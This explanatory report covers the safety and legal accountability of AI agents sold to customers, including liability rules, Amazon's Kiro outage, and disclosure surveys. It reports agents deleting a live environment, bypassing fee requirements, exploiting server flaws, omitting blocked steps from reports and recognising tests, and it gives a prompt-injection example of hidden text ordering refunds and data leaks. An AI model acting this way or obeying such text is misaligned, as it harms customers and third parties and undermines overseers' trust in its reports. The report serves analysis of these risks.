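# Safety and accountability when firms sell AI agents to customers

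## How AI agents came to be sold, and who is involved

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as running code, sending messages or making payments, without a person approving each one. Technology companies first used agents for their own work, mostly programming. They now sell agents to businesses for coding, customer service and office tasks, and to consumers for everyday errands. Software that one company builds therefore acts with a customer's money, data and accounts. When an agent makes a costly mistake, several parties may have contributed to it, and courts, legislators, insurers and the companies' own lawyers are still working out who should have prevented it and who should pay.

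People in the field do not agree on exactly what counts as an agent. Anthropic (2026), which makes the Claude models, acknowledged this in a submission to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body that had asked for advice on agent security. The company's working definition is that an agent can decide what actions to take and then take them, using outside tools and services, on behalf of a user. A chatbot that only answers questions is not an agent under this definition because it takes no action. Neither is a program that pays the same invoices on the first of every month, because a programmer fixed every step in advance.

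### One task, step by step

A hypothetical homeware shop uses an agent to handle refunds. The shop has set the agent's goal, which is to settle refund requests according to its returns policy. A shopper writes that her kettle arrived cracked and she wants her money back.

A program called the harness, which lets a model run as an agent, bundles her message with the returns policy and a list of available tools, and sends the bundle to the model. The model returns text containing a plan to find the order, check the delivery date and apply the policy. The text also contains a tool call, which is a request in a fixed format, here for a search of the order database. The model cannot open the database, so the harness runs the search and finds one $60 kettle, delivered nine days ago. It adds the result to the bundle and sends everything back, because the model stores nothing between calls.

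This time the model returns a call for a $60 refund. The harness compares the amount with the shop's limit, say $100, and sends the call straight to the payment service because the refund is below it. If the refund were above the limit, the harness would add an approval step, holding the call until an employee agreed. The payment service confirms the refund, the model drafts an apology to the shopper, and the loop ends.

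Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, describes much the same loop. Burgess points out that one company may supply the wrapper, another the model and several others the tools, and that none of them directly determines what the combination does.

Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the tools it can call, the harness, and the environment (the limits on which files and networks the agent can reach). It argues that the harness and the environment, more than the model, determine how much damage a failure does. That view is convenient for a model developer, since customers and other firms often configure those two layers, but the refund loop supports it. If someone tricks the model into requesting a $5,000 refund, the $100 limit still blocks the payment.

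### From in-house tool to product

Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, is the best-documented case of an agent moving from internal use to sale. Bloomberg's *The Surprise Hit That Made Anthropic Into an AI Juggernaut* (2026) reports that an employee, Boris Cherny, started it as a side project, and that engineers across the company used it for months before it became a product. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Cherny whether he was forcing people to use it. According to Station F's *Boris Cherny, Anthropic*, the company had no marketing plan and released the tool because its own staff relied on it every day.

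The public got a research preview in February 2025. A version for office work, Claude Cowork, followed in January 2026, and by September Anthropic had begun merging it with its ordinary chat product. These dates come from the prospectus for Anthropic's stock market listing, as quoted in *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also sells the building blocks for agents to firms that want to make their own, and describes them in the prospectus as "the same ones we use to build our own applications."

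Cherny described this order to Fortune (2026) as a deliberate policy of testing with technical customers before extending the capabilities to everyone else. A company that depends on a tool all day will find many of its faults before customers do. But the early testers were engineers, who could read the agent's code and notice when it was wrong. Cowork is for people for whom, according to the prospectus, "the underlying code is abstracted away," so months of trouble-free use by programmers are weaker evidence of how well it will work for them.

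Anthropic's Claude Code reached $1 billion in annualised revenue (recent revenue scaled up to a full year) within six months of launch and later passed $2.5 billion, according to Futurum Group's *Anthropic Files For IPO, Looking to Beat OpenAI to the Punch*. Anthropic took in $16.8 billion from everything it sells in the third quarter of 2026, according to a Bloomberg figure repeated in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Spending varies widely among customers. Rijo reports that 11,900 customers spend more than $100,000, while business users who do not write code average less than $75 a month.

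Salesforce, which sells software for managing sales and customer service, has published more about its agents than most sellers. It launched its agent product, Agentforce, in September 2024. About a year later it had closed nearly 10,000 paid deals, and the product's annual recurring revenue had passed $500 million, CIO Dive reported. Salesforce (2026) put that revenue above $1.5 billion in August 2026, up more than 240% in a year. But that quarter it also began counting other AI products, including Slackbot, the assistant in its messaging service, so an unknown part of the growth comes from the wider definition.

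In December, Salesforce dropped the revenue figure from its results, as Faisal (2026) noticed in *Salesforce Stops Reporting AI Revenue After Four Quarters*. It gave a count of tasks instead, which was 7.2 billion for the quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Salesforce Raises Revenue Outlook as AI Use Grows in Fiscal Q3* (2026). That is 80% more than the 4 billion Salesforce now gives for the earlier quarter. The company had originally announced 3.2 billion for that quarter in August, and a comparison with that figure would wrongly suggest that use had more than doubled. The count doesn't show how many of the tasks the agents got right.

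### Four ways to sell an agent

Some agents are tools that the customer runs. Claude Code and Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, run in the developer's own environment, often with the developer's passwords and access. The customer can confine the agent to a sandbox, a sealed-off area where mistakes do little harm, but may neglect to do so.

Other agents run on the provider's computers, and the customer only configures them. In November 2026, OpenAI began letting American online retailers and service firms launch "Business Agents" inside its chatbot, ChatGPT. The agents must identify themselves as AI, keep prices accurate, avoid pressure tactics, and get the user's explicit approval for a purchase or for sharing personal data (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI lets businesses claim ChatGPT profiles and launch their own agents*). Buyers still pay on the retailer's own website. OpenAI trains the model, provides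 the agent, and owns the platform where shoppers use it. It also sells the same agent as an advertisement.

When a firm sells a finished service, the customer buys a result, such as a settled complaint, and may never deal with the agent that produces it. Sellers of such services often use outcome-based pricing, charging for each completed task instead of for each user or month, which makes it important to settle who pays when the agent completes a task wrongly. Much of the investment has gone into customer service. Salesforce paid $3.6 billion for Fin, a customer service automation firm, and agreed to pay $2.7 billion for another, Cresta, according to *Salesforce's stock nosedives as soft guidance undermines a stellar quarter* (Wheatley, 2026).

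Personal agents, such as OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse, work for individual consumers and use the consumers' own accounts. These customers have no IT department, and the businesses their agents deal with may not want to interact with software at all.

The forms mix in practice. Wheatley also describes a Salesforce plug-in that connects ChatGPT and Dots to a company's customer records. A salesperson who uses it to update an account relies on two providers for one task.

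### Who can see and control what

Suppose the shop in the refund example rents its agent from a specialist provider, which pays a model developer for each call to the model. The agent can also report missing parcels to the delivery firm. It misreads a shopper's complaint and reports that a particular driver stole her parcel, and the driver loses a week of shifts.

| Party | Role in the example | What it can see | What it can control |
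|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Trains the model | The text that reaches the model, within the limits of its contracts; nothing of the shop itself | Training, built-in safeguards, rules of use, the retirement of old versions |
| Agent provider | Rents out the refund agent | Logs from all its customers, though rarely whether a given refund was right | The harness, the standard tools, the default limits, updates |
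| Customer | The shop | Its orders, its policy and the complaints that follow | Permissions, the refund limit, approval steps, whether to use the agent at all |
| End user | The shopper | A chat window | What she types and attaches |
| Third party | The driver | Nothing until the shifts vanish | Nothing |

The shopper has a contract with the shop and can hold it to its returns policy, but she has none with the provider or the model developer. To them she is also a third party, even though she uses the agent directly.

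### What changes on sale

When a company uses an agent it built, the builders can talk directly to the people whose files it changed. A provider with thousands of customers mostly cannot know the setting its agent works in, and this matters more for agents than for ordinary software. Anthropic gives three examples. A user asks an agent to delete last month's emails and all emails from a certain person, and the agent deletes both sets, although the user meant only last month's emails from that person. An agent without access to email passes on a message by editing a calendar invitation. An agent barred from the personnel system works out colleagues' salaries from budget documents and offer letters in shared storage. Nobody attacked these agents, and they did not malfunction. Each stayed within its permissions, meaning the accounts, data and actions it was technically able to use. Whether a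 workaround is welcome often depends on facts that neither the agent nor a distant provider can see.

The customer sets those permissions, often long before it buys an agent. Salesforce uses this as a selling point. According to Wheatley, one of its executives told reporters that the permissions and controls companies have already established "carry through" to the connected AI products. Customers don't have to configure them again, but any permissions they set carelessly will also apply to the agent. A clerk whose login opens the whole customer database will probably look at a few dozen records a day, whereas an agent with the same login could go through all of them in a morning.

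Asking users to approve an agent's actions helps, but it becomes less effective with repeated use. An agent may take hundreds of actions in a session, and people who see hundreds of requests get into the habit of clicking yes, a problem Anthropic calls consent fatigue. The company prefers to show the user a plan before work starts and to train its model, Claude, to ask when it is unsure. Claude stops to check what the user wants on 16.4% of turns in the hardest work and less than half as often in the simplest. These figures don't show whether it asks at the right moments, and Anthropic admits that it may not.

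A faulty in-house agent harms one company, but a faulty agent sold to many customers can harm all of them at once. If the refund provider ships an update that misreads delivery dates, every shop using its agent starts refusing valid claims on the same morning, and no single shop can tell that others have the same problem. Companies favour gradual release as a remedy. Anthropic first gave its browsing agent, Claude in Chrome, to about a thousand subscribers and used what it learned to add safeguards before opening it to all paying users. Outsiders cannot easily check how far other providers follow this practice.

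The driver is also affected, but did not choose to use the agent, had no way to opt out, and may never learn that software wrote the report. By contrast, Anthropic's employees knew that they were using an experimental tool, and a business customer can at least read the terms.

### Prompt injection

Selling agents also exposes them to strangers who want to harm the customer. Prompt injection is an attack in which someone plants instructions in material that an agent reads, so that the agent acts against its customer's wishes. It works because a model receives everything as one body of text, including a shop's policy, a shopper's complaint and the contents of an attachment. The model has no reliable way to tell a legitimate instruction from a sentence that only looks like one.

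A fraudster could send the refund agent a photograph of a broken lamp and write in faint letters along the edge that the manager has approved a refund to a particular card, and that the agent should include the last twenty customers' addresses in its reply. A human clerk would dismiss this, but an agent may comply, and the shop's staff may never see the lettering. Web pages, documents and the output of other companies' tools can also contain such text, so each extra tool gives an attacker another way in. If an agent stores notes between sessions, a false instruction can enter its memory and take effect weeks later, when no one is checking the original message.

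Developers train models to resist these attacks and add classifiers, smaller programs that scan for them. Anthropic does both but says no model will ever be perfectly robust. In March 2026 it said its list of threats came more from its own research and testing than from observed attacks. It also said ordinary phishing still paid criminals better, but it expected that to change as agents gained access to more valuable things.

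Blame for the attack is hard to assign. The fraudster is the obvious culprit but is usually out of reach. The developer could have trained a more resistant model, the provider could have kept untrusted attachments away from the payment tool, and the shop could have denied the agent access to other customers' addresses.

### The legal terms

Contracts settle part of this. In the refund example, the two that matter are the one between the model developer and the provider and the one between the provider and the shop.

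An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover specified losses or legal claims that another party faces. If the provider indemnifies the shop against copyright claims, it pays the lawyers and the damages when such a claim arises. If the driver sues over a false accusation and the indemnity does not cover accusations, the shop bears those costs itself. The provider also needs enough money to keep its promise, which a start-up may not have.

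A liability cap limits how much one side can recover from the other, often to the fees the customer paid over the previous year. Under such a cap, a shop that pays $30,000 a year for an AI agent and loses $400,000 to the agent's mistaken refunds could recover at most $30,000, however strong its case. Courts will not enforce every cap, and fraud is a common exception. Anthropic's commercial terms include a liability cap.

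The driver signed nothing. No cap binds him, but no contract helps him either, and he needs a rule of general law.

Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. He would have to show that the defendant owed him a duty of care, that it did less than a reasonable firm would have done, and that this caused his loss. Against the shop he has a decent argument: a sensible retailer does not let software accuse people of theft without a human check. Against the provider he would need to know how it tested the agent, and the provider holds those records. Many courts are also reluctant to compensate strangers for purely financial loss, such as missed wages, where there is no injury or damage to property. (A claim for defamation might serve him better.)

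Product liability makes the maker or seller of a defective product liable for the harm it causes, often without proof of carelessness. The claimant must prove the defect, the harm and the link between them. Lawmakers designed these rules mainly for bodily injury and damaged property, so they suit burns from an exploding kettle much better than money lost through a mistaken refund. Lawyers have argued for decades over whether software is a "product", and the European Union has now legislated on the question.

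Agency law decides when a party is bound by, or liable for, the acts of another party authorised to act for it. If a shop assistant promises a refund, the shop owes it. The shop may owe it even if the manager had privately forbidden such promises, as long as the shop gave customers good reason to think the assistant could make them. Employers are also liable for many of the wrongs employees commit in the course of their work.

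An AI agent is not an agent in the legal sense, because it is not a legal person. It cannot consent to act for anyone or owe a duty of loyalty, it has no assets to pay damages, and nobody can sue it. Companies are not human either, but legislators made them legal persons that can hold assets and appear in court. When a human agent oversteps, the injured party can sometimes sue that person as well as the employer, but when an AI agent oversteps, they can only sue the people and firms around it. The provider is a company, so it can be the shop's agent in the legal sense.

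Which of those firms should be held responsible is debatable. Burgess argues that whoever receives an output and acts on it is responsible, because they could have refused. The firm that assembles the agent is therefore responsible for following the model, and the end user bears the final responsibility for using the whole chain. This is a theory of causation, not a statement of law, and product liability takes the opposite approach by letting an injured person bypass the shop and sue the manufacturer. Burgess's theory also places the heaviest burden on end users, who see the least of what the agent does. For example, a shopper using a chat window is in no position to refuse a tool call.

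Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard start from the owner instead. *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?* (Farrar, 2026) describes their proposal, which borrows from medieval English law on animals and sorts AI systems by how dangerous they are and whether someone can be held to account for them. Low-risk systems with a clear owner are Pomeranians, and the owner repairs the damage and compensates the victim. Their example is a New York City chatbot that told businesses they could take a share of their workers' tips. Dangerous systems under human control are pit bulls and need closer regulation. Ownerless but mostly harmless systems are foxes, and dangerous systems for which nobody can be held to account are wolves.

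The refund agent is clearly a "Pomeranian", but three firms have some control over it, and the categories alone don't determine how much each should pay. Weinstock expects it to become harder to trace what happened as agents hand work to other agents. If the refund agent passes the parcel query to the delivery firm's agent, and that agent consults a third, the record of how the driver came to be accused is split across the computers of companies the driver has never heard of.

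## Amazon's use and sale of the coding agent Kiro

Amazon sells the coding agent Kiro and also uses it on its own systems. Its cloud computing division, Amazon Web Services (AWS), launched Kiro in July 2025. AWS is the agent provider, but other companies train many of the models Kiro uses. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) lists models from Anthropic, OpenAI and several Chinese developers. When Amazon's engineers run Kiro on the company's cloud services, Amazon is also the customer, and a mistake can affect businesses that rent those services but never chose to use an AI agent.

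### The interruption of December 2025

In mid-December 2025, AWS engineers let Kiro change a live system, and a tool that businesses use to track their cloud spending stopped working in part of mainland China. The Financial Times reported this in February 2026, citing four people familiar with the matter. Amazon published a reply the next day. The table combines that reply with what the company told the newspaper.

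| Detail | Financial Times's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Task | To resolve an issue, with no further description | Not stated |
| Permissions | The same as the human operator's | "Broader permissions than expected", from a misconfigured role |
| Approval | No second person approved the change | By default, Kiro asks before acting |
| Action | Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | Not mentioned |
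| Length | 13 hours | "Brief", with no figure |
| Service | A system for exploring AWS costs | AWS Cost Explorer, and no other service |
| Effect | An interruption for customers | One of 39 regions affected, no customer inquiries |

Both sides agree on the month, the service and the excessive permissions. The 13 hours and the deletion come from anonymous sources, but Amazon disputed neither in the reply it wrote to correct inaccuracies. The exact task Kiro was given remains unknown, which is a serious gap because the deletion would look very different if Kiro had been told to rebuild a broken system rather than repair one setting.

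An environment is the servers, settings and data a program runs on. Programmers often delete and rebuild one during testing, when nobody depends on it. In a live system, the service is down until the rebuild finishes. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)* (Quinn, 2026) adds that Kiro deleted and rebuilt the environment through CloudFormation, AWS's tool for building systems from written templates. Quinn also says that Cost Explorer failed across AWS's whole China partition, which would make "one of 39 regions" an understatement, but he gives no source for either point.

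Amazon employees also told the Financial Times about an earlier outage involving another of the company's coding tools, Amazon Q Developer. Amazon told the newspaper that "in both instances, this was user error" and that the second incident had not affected a customer-facing AWS service. In its published reply, Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". These statements are hard to reconcile, though both could be true if the other incident affected only an internal system. Someone who read only the published reply would conclude that there had been no second incident.

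### Whether "user error" is a fair description

In AWS, a role is a set of permissions that a person or program takes on. Amazon argues that a misconfigured role caused the interruption and that any developer tool or manually typed command could have done the same. Amazon is right about access, since Kiro's attempt would have failed if the role had not allowed deletion.

But the agent still chose to make the deletion that the role allowed. A script with the same role would have done what its author wrote, and an engineer working by hand might well have looked for a smaller repair first. To show that the agent made no difference, Amazon would need to compare how often agents and engineers choose destructive fixes when they have the same permissions. The company told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence of more mistakes with AI tools, but it gave no figures.

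Amazon's explanation is also incomplete. If Kiro asks for authorisation by default, a role with broad permissions does not explain why this default did not prevent the deletion. Either the engineer approved the deletion or someone had set Kiro to proceed without asking, but Amazon's statements don't establish which.

"User error" is a fair description if the engineer read a clear warning that Kiro was about to delete a live system and clicked yes. It is less fair if the approval request was vague or came after many harmless ones. If someone had turned off approval requests, whether the description is fair depends largely on whether Kiro let them waive approval for reading files while keeping it for deletions, which was up to Amazon as the seller.

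Amazon also decided to let the agent act with all of its operator's permissions. Employees told the Financial Times that the company treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator. Amazon could instead have given the agent a narrower role, or blocked the deletion of live systems whatever the role allowed, much as the $100 limit in the refund example holds even if the model requests more. Amazon was also pressing its staff to use these tools. It had set a target for 80% of developers to use AI for coding at least once a week, and it tracked adoption closely. A company that urges people to use a tool and lets it inherit their full access should expect mistakes such as an over-broad role.

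When a coding agent causes damage inside Amazon, the company bears the cost whether it blames the engineer or the agent. For a paying customer, that assignment of blame could determine who bears the loss. For example, a coding agent deleted the database of PocketOS, a small software company.

### Safeguards and later incidents

After the December interruption, Amazon introduced staff training and mandatory peer review for production access (access to live systems). According to the Financial Times, the engineers had acted without a second person's approval, which peer review restores. The Stack, a technology news site, asked whether "production access" included access by an agent. Quinn objects that the remedy depends on experienced reviewers while Amazon is dismissing thousands of staff. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the company cut about 14,000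 corporate jobs in October 2025 and another 16,000 in January.

In March 2026, Amazon's retail website had four incidents of the highest severity in one week. One kept shoppers from checking out or seeing prices for six hours. Roytburg describes an internal document that listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a run of incidents since the third quarter of 2025. Someone removed the reference before the meeting the document was prepared for.

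Amazon replied that only one of the incidents involved an AI tool and that none involved AI-written code. In that incident, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that the tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called the cause "unrelated to AI" and said its systems had allowed a user error to have a broader impact than it should have. Amazon was more candid here than in its account for December, since it admitted a weakness in the surrounding systems. An approval step would not necessarily prevent this kind of failure, because there was already a person between the AI tool and the live system, and that person believed the advice.

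Business Insider obtained an internal review that gives the AI a larger role. On 2 March, shoppers saw wrong delivery times, and Amazon lost nearly 120,000 orders. The review named Q as one of the primary contributors, according to *Amazon may have lost 120,000 orders because of its AI coding tool*. Amazon's public statement doesn't date the wiki incident, so it's unclear whether the two accounts concern the same event. If they do, they differ on whether bad advice from an AI tool counts as a cause.

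The remedy is similarly disputed. The Financial Times reported, in *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages*, that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior colleague's approval for AI-assisted changes. Amazon denied introducing new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools. NDTV reported that the company began a 90-day "code safety reset" covering 335 critical systems, with two reviews and written documentation required before a change. A rule that slows every change, AI-assisted or not, would be consistent with Amazon's denial. It would also be the better rule if the weakness lay in the release process. Some of the failures did involve two-person authorisation that was missing or that staff had bypassed, as quoted in *Millions of lost orders, website errors, and 'sharp edges'*.

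Amazon admitted to a later failure, in which it accidentally spent $1.8 million on a coding project using Anthropic's Claude and nobody noticed for nearly five months, according to *Amazon's AI agents racked up huge bills while executives try to explain* (Udinmwen, 2026). *An update from Amazon engineering leadership on the role of the developer* (Terkowitz, 2026) explains that Amazon revised its job guideline for software engineers in October to stress that the outcome matters more than which tools they use. That is a sensible standard for judging an engineer's work, but it also makes the engineer answerable for whatever the agent does.

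### In-house use as a safety trial

Sellers often present their own use of an agent as a reason to trust it. Kiro's developers have published a fairly detailed example. Somarouthu's team, which runs the servers behind Kiro, investigates its own failures with the same command-line version that customers buy. An alarm opens a ticket, a program starts a Kiro session for that ticket, and the agent searches logs and posts a diagnosis with links to its evidence. When one alarm went off at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, the diagnosis was ready 13 minutes and 35 seconds later. The engineer on call read it and decided what to do.

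This use of the agent tests some things well, because alarms recur and thousands of runs expose faults that a short laboratory test would miss. The engineers know the servers well enough to recognise a wrong diagnosis, and they can correct the agent's instructions the same night. They keep 107 written playbooks for different situations, and the system feeds each of their corrections into later sessions. Somarouthu describes his own team's work on the product's website, so he probably did not choose the worst examples, but he does report failures.

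The agent also works under tight limits. It reaches AWS accounts through read-only roles, and 96.9% of its tool calls only read information. With those permissions it could not have deleted Cost Explorer. The team's good results therefore support using Kiro as an investigator with read-only access, but they are weak evidence of how it would perform for a customer who runs it from an administrator's account. A customer may also lack the years of runbooks and incident notes that the agent relies on, or its documentation may be out of date, as was an Amazon wiki that misled an AI tool.

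McLaughlin reports in *AWS Took its Time Disclosing Security Flaw in AI Coding Tool* that a hacker put malicious code into Q Developer that ordered it to delete data from customers' computers. Years of ordinary in-house use would not reveal how the product responds to such an attack, because colleagues rarely attack the tools they share. The $1.8 million bill suggests that in-house use can also miss faults that only cost money. These can run for months, whereas users quickly repair faults that set off an alarm or stop a page from loading.

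Salesforce's use of Agentforce on its own help site is a harder test than Amazon's use of Kiro in one respect, because the users are customers with real problems and any of them could be hostile. It is easier in another, because the agent answers questions about Salesforce's products from documents that Salesforce wrote and can correct. A shop that uses Agentforce for refunds gives it access to other people's records and the power to pay out money. Roytburg quotes Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, as saying he needed fewer people after cutting 4,000 support jobs. That is evidence of saved labour, which is a poor measure of safety because a shopper who gives up after a wrong answer also saves the company work.

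Anthropic examined its internal use more formally in its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August. The report considers how Anthropic's models might cause catastrophic harm through misalignment, in which a model pursues aims its developers did not intend. By then Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code merged into the company's production systems, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). Anthropic's internal protections include automated monitoring after the fact, human review of code changes, sandboxes, and classifiers that can block an action. Even with these protections, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from very low to low, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

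The report also argues that such a catastrophe is less likely to come from customers' use than from use inside Anthropic. That is plausible, since a misaligned model could do the most damage where it helps build its successors. But the argument covers only catastrophes, so it is no reassurance to someone worried about a deleted database or a mistaken refund.

The report received limited outside scrutiny. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), of METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, relied on the report alone for their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, but it redacted nothing and the reviewers did not change their conclusions.

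In-house use can also harm outsiders. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and got around a token or fee requirement for accessing data. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic says the effects were minimal, and it notified each agency. It deserves credit for publishing the cases, but the website owners had not agreed to take part in a trial.

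Anthropic says in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it is building controls to prevent employees from "accidentally running agents with weaker mitigations". An AWS engineer whose access role was too broad made a similar mistake. Both companies responded with new controls, but Anthropic describes the mistake as something its systems should prevent.

### What Amazon leaves to its customers

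AWS has long divided responsibility for security with its customers under its shared responsibility model. AWS protects the buildings, hardware and basic software of its cloud, and customers are responsible for what they run there and who can access it. A misconfigured role in a customer's account is therefore the customer's responsibility. This division suits an agent less well than a database. A database does what its owner configures it to do, but the choice to delete and rebuild comes from the agent's AI model and harness, neither of which the customer builds.

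A walkthrough on AWS's developer blog, which explains how customers can have Kiro repair faults unattended, shows the division in practice. The customer starts Kiro in a mode where it asks no questions and approves tools in advance for reading, writing, searching and running shell commands. Kiro edits the code on a separate branch and proposes the change. The customer's release system applies the change only after a developer has reviewed it.

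The review is a safeguard for the code, but shell commands run before it, with whatever permissions the job has. If those permissions extend to the live system, a command could delete it before there was anything to review. The customer sets the permissions, so safety depends on the customer configuring roles correctly. Amazon says its own engineers failed to do this in December.

Newer products make close supervision less likely. According to InfoQ's *AWS Open Sources Kiro Crew for Asynchronous Coding Agents* (2026), AWS released Kiro Crew in August 2026 so that agents could continue migrations and incident investigations without active supervision. In Doerrfeld's *One engineer, 50 agents* (2026), Kathy Kam, a director of engineering at AWS, says agents shift engineers' attention towards planning and design at the start of a job. This shift happens because nobody can check each action of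 fifty agents, the number in the article's title.

AWS has responded by putting more emphasis on controls. *Trust and security top of mind* (Kelly, 2026) reports that its chief executive, Matt Garman, made governance, security and the monitoring of agents central to the strategy he presented in December 2026. Such controls help customers who configure them well. To protect itself, the Kiro team uses read-only roles and leaves the final decision to an engineer, and customers can do the same. But AWS's own engineers, despite their expertise, failed to limit Kiro's access in December 2025, so a seller should not count on its customers to do better.

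## What sellers disclose about their agents and what tests can show

A business choosing an agent cannot see how the seller built it, so it has to judge the product largely by what the seller publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) surveyed what the makers of 30 agents had made public by 31 December 2025.

### How the authors built the Index

The list started with 95 candidates, found mostly by asking AI research tools for significant agents. To qualify, an agent had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into steps, change things outside the chat window and handle loosely worded instructions. It also had to be publicly or commercially important, and having a developer worth at least $1 billion was enough to meet that test. Finally, the public had to be able to use it for general work without programming skills. That rule excluded pure coding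 tools such as GitHub Copilot, but not Claude Code, which people can also use for other tasks. The final list has 12 chat products, 5 agents that operate a browser or device, and 13 business platforms, including Salesforce's Agentforce.

Annotators filled in 45 fields for each agent, including its price, the legal entity behind it, approval steps and outside testing. Each annotator handled the same fields for every agent, which helps consistency, and a second person checked every entry. The annotators read documents and tried demonstrations but ran no tests of their own.

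Each company received a draft by email on 12 December 2025, with a request for corrections by 11 January. Only 23% responded, and only four of the 30 agents drew substantive comments. The holidays probably reduced the response rate, although the correction form has stayed open since.

### What the companies had published

| Information | Agents with it, of 30 | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Safety evaluation of the agent itself | 4 | ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use |
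| Internal safety results | 5 | The other 25 disclose none |
| Documented third-party testing | 3 | Claude, ChatGPT, OpenAI Codex |
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 | Four others run autonomously with no documented stop |
| A sandbox or similar containment | 9 | Mostly coding and browser agents |
| Scores on capability tests | 9 | Often without matching safety results |

The count of four safety evaluations is generous. Staufer and colleagues include their full entry for Claude Code as a sample, and under safety evaluations it cites a section on misuse in the system card for Opus 4.5, the underlying model. Elsewhere in the paper, they say that only ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use have their own system cards.

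The figures for outside testing don't quite add up either. The paper reports finding no information for 23 agents, which leaves seven, but it lists only three as documented. HubSpot's Breeze may be one of the other four, because HubSpot had a security firm try to break into it but published neither the method nor the results. Claude Code is not among the three, although its sample entry lists an outside test.

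A test of the model alone can miss faults that come from the harness, the tools or the permissions. In the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, Staufer says many developers "tick the AI safety box" by focusing on the model and disclose little or nothing about the agent built on it.

Stop controls are better documented, but their usefulness varies. On some business platforms, the customer can only stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. A shop whose refund agent began misreading delivery dates might have to shut down its order-tracking agent too, and no stop control would recover refunds the agent had already paid.

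Business platforms lacked public information in 66% of the safety fields, compared with 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. This may be partly because firms selling to businesses share test results privately during negotiations. But these platforms also tend to leave safeguards to the customer, much as AWS does with Kiro, and a customer who must configure them needs to know what the seller has already tested.

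### What an empty field means

An entry of "None found" means that no public information could be found, and "None" appears only where something was confirmed not to exist. Most of the safety gaps are marked "None found", so they do not prove that a company skipped the work. A seller may keep results private to avoid helping attackers, or because its lawyers worry about how the results would look in court. A buyer cannot rely on unpublished tests but can ask to see them before signing.

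A filled field proves little about quality. The entries average 14 words and record whether a company described a test, without judging whether the test was good. The search covered only English and Mandarin, and the selection rules favour big companies, so the small specialist that might rent out a refund agent is probably missing.

The survey's latest edition is from 2025, so it leaves out personal agents launched since then, such as Dots. It also cannot show whether disclosure is improving, because the previous edition covered 67 agents under different rules and the two editions share only nine fields.

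Other surveys cover the models that agents run on. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026) reports that average disclosure had fallen in the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores model developers. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns on AI risk, listed the outsiders who had tested OpenAI's models before release. These testers looked mainly at cyberattacks and at biological and chemical dangers, and none had continuous access for more than three weeks.

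Such tests can still improve a product. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, reports in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) that it got access on 26 October and found that an early version of OpenAI's model, with its external filters off, rarely refused requests for help in evading biological screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every such request, and released the model on 17 November. The change was a safety gain, but a shop can't learn from these tests how an agent would handle refunds.

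### What a buyer can learn from a system card

A system card is a document in which a developer describes a model, the tests it ran and the results. The unflattering results are often the most useful to buyers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers prompt injection, obedience to restrictions, deception of users and behaviour in simulated workplaces, among other topics.

OpenAI released two newer models, GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, in November. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that they took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. But in two tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file.

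Suppose the homeware shop asks its agent to check each day's refunds against the courier's delivery file. One evening the file is missing, so the agent checks what it can and reports that the refunds are in order. They may well be, but the manager would have looked for the file if the report had mentioned that it was missing. An approval step has the same weakness if the approver relies on the agent's own summary.

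A buyer who knows about this fault can guard against it with a harness that records every failed tool call, including those the model omits from its report. OpenAI found that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce the omissions. A customer who gets the same model through another company's agent may not have those instructions and has to ask the agent provider, because the model's system card can't show whether that agent includes them.

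The result also complicates upgrades. Switching customers from GPT-6 Astra to GPT-6.2 Astra would probably give them an agent that oversteps less often but discloses less about what went wrong. That might suit a shop that checks the agent's reports carefully but leave one that takes them on trust worse off.

Some tests recur, which helps buyers compare one developer's models over time. The test for unmentioned obstacles also appears in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), the system card for an October update. Comparing different companies is harder. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that AI companies do not make standardised safety claims that others could cleanly verify. She is writing about the risk of humanity losing control of AI, but a buyer comparing two refund agents has much the same difficulty. She adds that it is hard to tell whether training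 has simply taught models to game the tests. The GPT-6.2 card gives some grounds for that worry. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes OpenAI's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested.

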